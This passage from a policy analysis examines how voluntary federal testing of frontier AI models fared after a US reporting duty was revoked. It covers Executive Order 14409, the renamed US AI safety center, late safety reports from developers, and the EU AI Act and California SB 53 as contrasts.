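More leading developers therefore agreed to federal testing after the reporting duty ended than while it was in force. This is strong evidence that companies would cooperate without the duty. It is weaker evidence that they would cooperate without any pressure, because the day before the announcement, news had appeared that the White House was considering mandatory clearance of new models. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024 while California was debating SB 1047.

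### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, more than a week after cancelling a stricter version that he said could hurt American competitiveness. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that White House adviser David Sacks had pushed for a voluntary system and a shorter testing period, while others wanted mandatory testing.

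According to the law firm Skadden's guide to the order, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), agencies would develop a classified test of models' cyberattack abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licensing system.

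Biden's order required companies to provide information but gave officials no access to the models, whereas Trump's order lets companies give officials access voluntarily. Levi and colleagues point out that companies could still have reason to participate, because those that refuse might be less competitive for government contracts or miss out on early federal cybersecurity help. The new order also selects models by what they can do, so it avoids relying on a computing threshold that misses capable models. But it focuses on cyberattacks, so it does not replace the old duty to report tests for biological weapons and self-replication.

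The White House finalized the voluntary framework in August, weeks after AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It had not released the text by September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

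In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) had reported that the UK institute might not get access to the two companies' new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Cooperation with the US government may have contributed to this, though Conner's question does not establish that the framework was the reason.

The American center's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and still had no permanent head. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials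 told the AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally.

The center had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some of its work still reached the public, including a chemistry benchmark from a partnership with Scale AI, which the company released on October 28, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But without the evaluations, outsiders can no longer check whether companies are giving testers better access than in 2024.

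In September, Trump asked leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact and undertake "tremendous self-policing". His administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, a weakness shared by the July 2023 commitments.

### Why the revocation is a weak test

The parts of the duty that were new in 2023 are the hardest to observe, because companies' answers were confidential. If a developer weakened its security in February 2025, or stopped telling officials about its next training run, its system cards would probably not show it.

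Developers also had lapses in 2024, such as the rushed testing of GPT-4o, so that year isn't a steady baseline for comparison. A few similar cases in 2025 don't clearly show that practice got worse, and nobody has counted late reports for both years in the same way.

Trump changed much more than the reporting rule. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governments should favor "pro-growth AI policies". Companies could reasonably conclude that the new administration would not criticize them for publishing a safety report late.

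Competition was also increasing. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Fortune that companies felt more pressure to be fast and first. OpenAI released Deep Research, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3 within a few months. A company that launches models this often has less time to test each one and more chances to publish something late. But small updates may also need less testing, so the number of days spent testing each model is only a rough measure of how careful a company is.

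### Public duties in Europe and California

New binding rules complicate any comparison after mid-2025, but they offer a contrast with the US duty to report confidentially. The EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and requires developers to publish a report when they release such a model.

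SB 53 therefore covers missing and late reports like those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which section 4.2(a) did not. The missing and late reports all came before SB 53 or the EU's requirements applied. Google published its model card for Gemini 3 Pro promptly, but it did so after the EU's requirements had begun and after months of public criticism, so we can't tell from one launch which mattered more.

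Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index, and those that had signed the EU code did slightly better than those that had not. Most of the difference came from information about how people may use the models, and little from safety testing. Companies chose whether to sign, so the more open ones may have been more willing to sign. The researchers finished scoring before October 2025, about two months after the EU rules began to apply and before SB 53 took effect.

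Wan and colleagues thought the wide range of scores reflected how much each company valued transparency more than it reflected industry-wide pressure. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

SB 53's threshold would allow a better study. Researchers could compare how quickly the same developers published safety reports, and how detailed those reports were, before and after January 2026 for models above and below the law's threshold of 10^26 training operations. If reports came sooner or became more detailed only above the threshold, the law would be a likely cause.
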